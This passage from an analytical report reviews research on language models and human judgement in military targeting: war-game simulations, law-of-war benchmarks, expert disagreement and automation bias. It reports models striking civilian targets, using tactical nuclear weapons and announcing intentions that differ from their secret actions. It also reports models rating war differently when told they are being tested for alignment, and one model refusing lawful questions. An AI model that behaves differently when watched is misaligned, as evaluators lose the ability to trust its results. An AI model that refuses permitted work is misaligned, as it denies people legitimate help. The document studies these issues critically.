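The case against quantification is therefore strongest for software that combines all the harms and produces a verdict, and much weaker for separate estimates that show their uncertainty. For the substation, the staff could drop option C, give the direct and indirect deaths for A and B as ranges, and describe the political risks in words. The commander would then have to write down why the extra advantage of destroying the substation did or did not justify the deaths in the hospital.

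## Experiments on language models and on human judgement

Researchers can give the same hypothetical strike to several language models, or to several hundred people, and compare their choices. They have used this method to study how often models pick unlawful targets, whether legal experts agree with one another, and how readily future officers accept bad advice from software. No experiment can establish how many deaths are excessive, and very little of this work includes indirect harm.

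### Ninety simulated crises

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) simulated 90 crises with three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. Each model played all six invented nations in 30 crises, divided equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

The crisis began with a surprise attack by one nation on its neighbour and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, every nation chose up to three actions from a list of 30, and could also send messages. Half of the listed actions were strikes, five each on military targets such as an airbase, dual-use targets such as a power facility, and civilian targets such as a hospital. After each turn, the program summarised the consequences and gave the summary to all six nations.

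Drinkall calculated the average number of strikes per crisis on civilian targets (the civilian target rate) and on dual-use targets (the dual-use target rate). Each of these strikes also had a simulated casualty value, a fixed number of deaths for that type of target.

| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crises with at least one civilian strike | 66.7% | about 33% | 16.7% |
| Civilian strikes per crisis | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
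| Dual-use strikes per crisis | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Across all three models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, and the chance that a turn included a civilian strike rose from 2.5 to 25.3 per cent. The choice of model mattered more than the region, though LLaMA and Gemini were the only pair with a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes.

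The breach rates in the first row of the table depend on how long a crisis lasts and how many nations take part. Six nations choosing on each of 14 turns make 84 sets of choices. If each set had an independent 1.3 per cent chance of including a civilian strike, about two thirds of crises would include at least one.

However, the strikes were not independent. LLaMA's roughly 104 civilian strikes occurred in 20 crises and Gemini's 27 in five, an average of about five per affected crisis. Nations may have been retaliating, since their briefings included earlier attacks. An officer who asked the same model for one recommendation might see much less of this behaviour, because no other copies of the model would be striking back.

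### How the simulation counted casualties

Drinkall took the casualty values from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which records deaths in individual violent events. For each type of target, Drinkall averaged the deaths in the three deadliest events from 2015–2024 in which the target was clear. The events for power facilities killed 18, 8 and 5 civilians, an average of about 10, so each strike on a power facility counted as 10 deaths. Drinkall calls this number a "simulated non-combatant casualty value", which resembles the US term for the casualty threshold, but it is an assumed death toll and does not determine who may approve a strike.

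Three events are a weak basis for an average. The hospital value of 210 depends heavily on one event with 471 deaths, while the other two average 80. The same event in Congo is used to calculate the values for both ports and telecom hubs. The paper gives two values for a refugee camp, 86 in the main text and 64 in the appendix, which lists 86 as the value for a school. Drinkall warns that the values are useful only for comparing models and do not predict real casualties.

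The mean can mislead even when used only for comparison. A model that bombs only one hospital has a mean of 210 deaths. If it also bombs ten bridges, at 5 deaths each, the total rises to 260 deaths but the mean falls to about 24. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, so bombing a weapons factory beside a block of flats would add nothing to the measured harm.

None of Drinkall's measures captures indirect harm. The value for a power facility is based on people killed in the attacks themselves, not patients who died after the power failed. The dual-use rate counts a substation that supplies a hospital the same as one that supplies only a barracks. The list of actions given to the models stated that hitting a power facility would cause outages and affect nearby bases, but not who else would lose power. A model therefore had no information to distinguish the two substations, and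 sparing the hospital's supply would not have improved its score any more than sparing the barracks' supply.

A revised simulation could state how many patients depend on each substation and add their expected deaths to that substation's casualty value. The simulation would also need newer models, since developers have replaced all three that Drinkall tested. No replication with 2026 models appears to have been published.

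### Knowing the rule and applying it

A model can answer questions about the law correctly and still choose unlawful targets. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics. GPT-4o answered 95.4 per cent correctly, but it struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulated crises.

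In one sample question, a strike would probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer restates the proportionality rule and the duty to take precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian casualties make the attack unlawful and that the law sets no limit. The correct answer would be the same with 1,500 casualties, so the question tests whether a model can recognise the proportionality rule, but not whether it can judge a particular strike.

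Some models also refused to answer lawful questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined questions about when soldiers may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered its safety filters. A planner who asked such a model whether a strike was lawful might get no warning.

### War games and escalation

Escalation between states is the political effect that researchers have studied most in language models. Drinkall adapted a simulation that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024, in which earlier models played invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in Rivera's simulation escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that in rare cases arms races ended in nuclear use. It also describes a 2024 war game by Lamparth and colleagues about a US–China conflict, in which models could be more aggressive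 than national-security experts.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games between two nuclear powers. On every turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Each percentage is based on 14 results, counting both sides when a model played itself, so one result changes it by about 7 points. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, even when they were losing.

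GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

The games also tested how well models predict an opponent's reaction, which is close to what a planner would want from a forecast of political effects. In games without a deadline, the average error on an escalation scale that ran up to 1,000 was 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. Under deadlines, the models sometimes made very serious mistakes. In two such games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats and expected it to stop short of a nuclear strike, just before GPT-5.2 launched one. A forecast based on past behaviour could fail in the same way with an ally that has tolerated nine strikes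 and closes its airfield after the tenth. The opponents in Payne's games were also language models, so even perfect forecasts would not have shown that a model can predict a real government.

### How stable the answers are

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked eight models about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. They varied the deciding country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to every model five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when the deciding country was North Korea.

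All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. This is a strict test, because a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give it all five times for only 44 per cent of prompts. But such a model would give the same answer at least four times for about 84 per cent of prompts, and the actual figure was 67 per cent. The answers must therefore have been less stable for some prompts than for others. A planner who asked once would not know whether the answer was stable, but could find out by asking several times.

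The language a model reasons in can also affect its recommendations. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Allied staffs using the same software in their own languages could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis.

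### From a simulation to a deployed system

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. Each scenario gave a low or high value for each of five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Every model rated each of the 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one added sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

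The added sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and the score fell for all 20 models. Without the sentence, the chance of success affected the answers of 17 models most, but with it, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12.

After adjusting for the narrower range of answers, Chupilkin found that the average effect of civilian victims rose only from 0.81 to 0.88 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The effect of success fell from 1.14 to 0.79. An evaluator who included the sentence might conclude that most models give more weight to civilian deaths than to success, even though the same models gave more weight to success in ordinary use.

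Simulations like these can show that a model is capable of choosing a civilian target, and they can compare models under identical conditions, but they cannot show how often a deployed system would choose one. A deployed system has its own instructions, documents and restrictions, perhaps further training on military material, and people who review its output. These differences could make it safer or more dangerous than the public model. A military can also replace the model, as the Pentagon did in Maven during 2026, and earlier tests may then no longer apply.

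An armed force could learn more by testing its complete system on old target files, without labelling them as tests, and repeating each case several times. Chupilkin's method of changing one fact at a time would suit the substation case. Half the files would include a note that the substation supplies a hospital, and the rest would omit only that note. If the system ranked the substation equally high in both sets, its ranking would not account for indirect harm even when the file contained the information. No published test of a targeting system appears to have done this.

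### Disagreement among experts

Scoring a system's judgements of proportionality requires correct answers to compare them with, and experts do not agree on those answers. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested legal and moral experts from 11 countries, military officers from two countries and lay people. The researchers examined whether the experts gave similar answers, responded to relevant facts and resisted bias. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, where one of the researchers works, the study used two scenarios, and its participants included 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens.

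The experts differed considerably on how many civilians an attack on a lawful target may kill. Americans and non-Americans also differed. The nationalities of a panel's members could therefore affect its verdicts, which would matter to a coalition sharing one targeting program.

In a follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, three of the researchers argue that this disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance. They suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses on the character of the person who decides. This might help train commanders, but it would not provide a numerical value that programmers could use in software.

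*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) reports an experiment on targeted killings in which 331 lawyers and legal academics responded to relevant facts when judging proportionality. Experts can do this and still disagree about how much civilian harm is acceptable. For example, two lawyers might both think that ten more civilian deaths make a strike harder to justify, even if one would already have rejected it and the other would still approve it.

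Some of the disagreement may come from the short scenarios in such studies. Blank, Corn and Jensen objected that another survey about proportionality used scenarios that lacked context and asked people to judge the results of attacks instead of what the attacker expected, according to the survey author's reply on the legal forum Just Security. People who read a short scenario may fill in the missing facts differently, for example by assuming that an enemy headquarters is about to order an attack. A fuller target file could reduce this source of disagreement, but it would also give the experts more considerations to weigh differently.

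### What the disagreement means for training and scoring

The same disagreement would appear in the labels from which a program learns proportionality. Suppose developers ask five experts for the most civilian deaths they would accept in a strike on the headquarters, and they answer 0, 2, 5, 20 and 100. (These and later numbers in this section's examples are invented.) The average is about 25. A program that used it as a limit would accept a strike expected to kill 25 civilians, which four of the five experts would reject. The median, 5, is less sensitive to the highest answer, but two experts would still object to a strike expected to kill five.

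Developers could instead ask for a simple verdict on each strike. Suppose 60 per cent of a large group of experts call a strike proportionate and 40 per cent call it disproportionate. A program that gave the majority's answer would agree with a randomly chosen expert 60 per cent of the time, and no program could do better on that strike. Two randomly chosen experts would agree with each other only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

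If a company claimed 95 per cent accuracy on strikes as contested as this one, its developers must have removed the disagreement from the test. They might have used one lawyer's labels, treated the majority verdict as correct, or left out the hard cases.

The program would be more informative if it were trained on every expert's label to predict how the group would divide. A commander could then see that 60 per cent of the experts would probably approve a strike, and ask what the others object to. But the commander might also be tempted to assume that the strike is lawful because most of the experts would approve it.

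Experts may agree more often when they compare strikes than when they judge a single one. Even those with very different limits on acceptable civilian harm could agree that, for nearly the same military gain, cutting a branch power line is better than destroying transformers that also supply a hospital. Such comparisons would suit the duty to take precautions, which requires choosing between options, but they would not establish whether the better option is lawful.

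### Cadets, the public and bad advice

Even a well-tested program can give bad advice, so its safety depends partly on whether officers notice the errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. The members of the public had all attended university and were no older than 25. They took the test in 2022, and the cadets took it in May 2025.

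Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They saw each of ten images for 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

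The researchers measured automation bias as the share of rounds in which a participant changed an answer to follow wrong AI advice. They used only the five easier rounds, in which the image contained enough information to identify the aircraft. Cadets made this mistake in 3.9 per cent of rounds (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong AI advice and adjusted for factors such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

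Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in training. The public's rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group.

Kahn and colleagues found almost the same rate of algorithm aversion, which they defined as rejecting correct advice from the AI, among cadets (44.4 per cent) and the public (45.1 per cent). These figures are probably too high. The paper describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds suggests that the count included nearly all easy rounds with AI advice. Advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each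 would receive it about 524 times, close to the 516 rounds in the results. The count therefore seems to include cadets who rejected nothing, because they were right at first, heard the AI agree and kept their answer.

The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better supported, but its cause is unclear. The researchers suggest that West Point's training may help, and the cadets did know more about AI. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and public familiarity with AI grew between 2022 and 2025. The cadets also got 77 per cent correct in the practice task, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Since guessing would give about 50 per cent, many members of the public may have had little reason to trust their first answer over the adviser's. The study adjusts for practice scores, which reduces this concern but may not remove it.

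Identifying aircraft is also very different from approving a strike. The cadets could check an aircraft's features against a guide, while an officer who receives a casualty estimate may have no independent way to check it. Experienced officers under pressure from a commander might also behave differently from cadets taking a voluntary survey for a little course credit.

The experiment's most important limit for indirect harm is that it measured only errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice. It did not measure errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the software gave no warning. An officer who never asks about the hospital because it is not on the screen makes an error of omission. Planners would make the same kind of error if they left an old record unchecked because they expected Maven to flag it, as some personnel reportedly did before the Minab strike.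 Cadets who are good at rejecting wrong labels might still fail to notice when a label is missing.

### The missing experiment

To test directly whether forecasts of indirect harm change decisions, researchers would give two groups of officers the same strike to assess and include a forecast for only one group. Every officer's target file on the substation would describe the military advantage, the casualty estimate for the blast and the option of cutting the branch line. Half the files would add that the hospital has fuel for two days and that between 4 and 30 patients could die if the power stays off. Each officer would then approve the strike on the transformers, choose to cut the branch line or refuse both. Because the researchers would assign the files at random, a clear difference between the groups' decisions would show the effect of the forecast.

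It is uncertain whether anyone has run this experiment. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch) reports five related experiments, in which a total of 2,204 participants decided whether a pilot should bomb a dangerous enemy target if the bombing would also kill a bystander. Few approved when they knew that the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many approved when they did not know who the bystander was. A forecast that describes the people at risk as patients might therefore reduce approval more than one that gives only a number. But the bystander died in the bombing itself, and the experiments did not compare forecasts of later deaths.

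The forecast could also increase approval. An estimate of 4 to 30 deaths could reassure an officer who suspected that a blackout might kill hundreds, and another officer might stop looking for other harm because the file now seemed complete. To test for this, researchers could add two more groups, both with a note deep in the file that the hospital's generator is broken, and give only one of them a forecast of no patient deaths. If the group with the forecast approved the strike more often, the forecast would have made those officers less careful.

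The researchers could check whether officers respond more to a forecast of 30 deaths than to one of 4, and whether they choose the branch line more often when it would achieve nearly the same result. They could not score approval itself as wrong, because experts disagree about proportionality.

The experiment would need more participants than the earlier studies by Statman and colleagues, who recruited 234 officers, and Kahn and colleagues, who recruited 236 cadets. Suppose 70 per cent of officers would approve the strike without the forecast and 55 per cent with it. Researchers would need about 160 officers in each group, or 320 for the basic comparison, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If the forecast lowered approval only to 60 per cent, they would need about 350 in each group.
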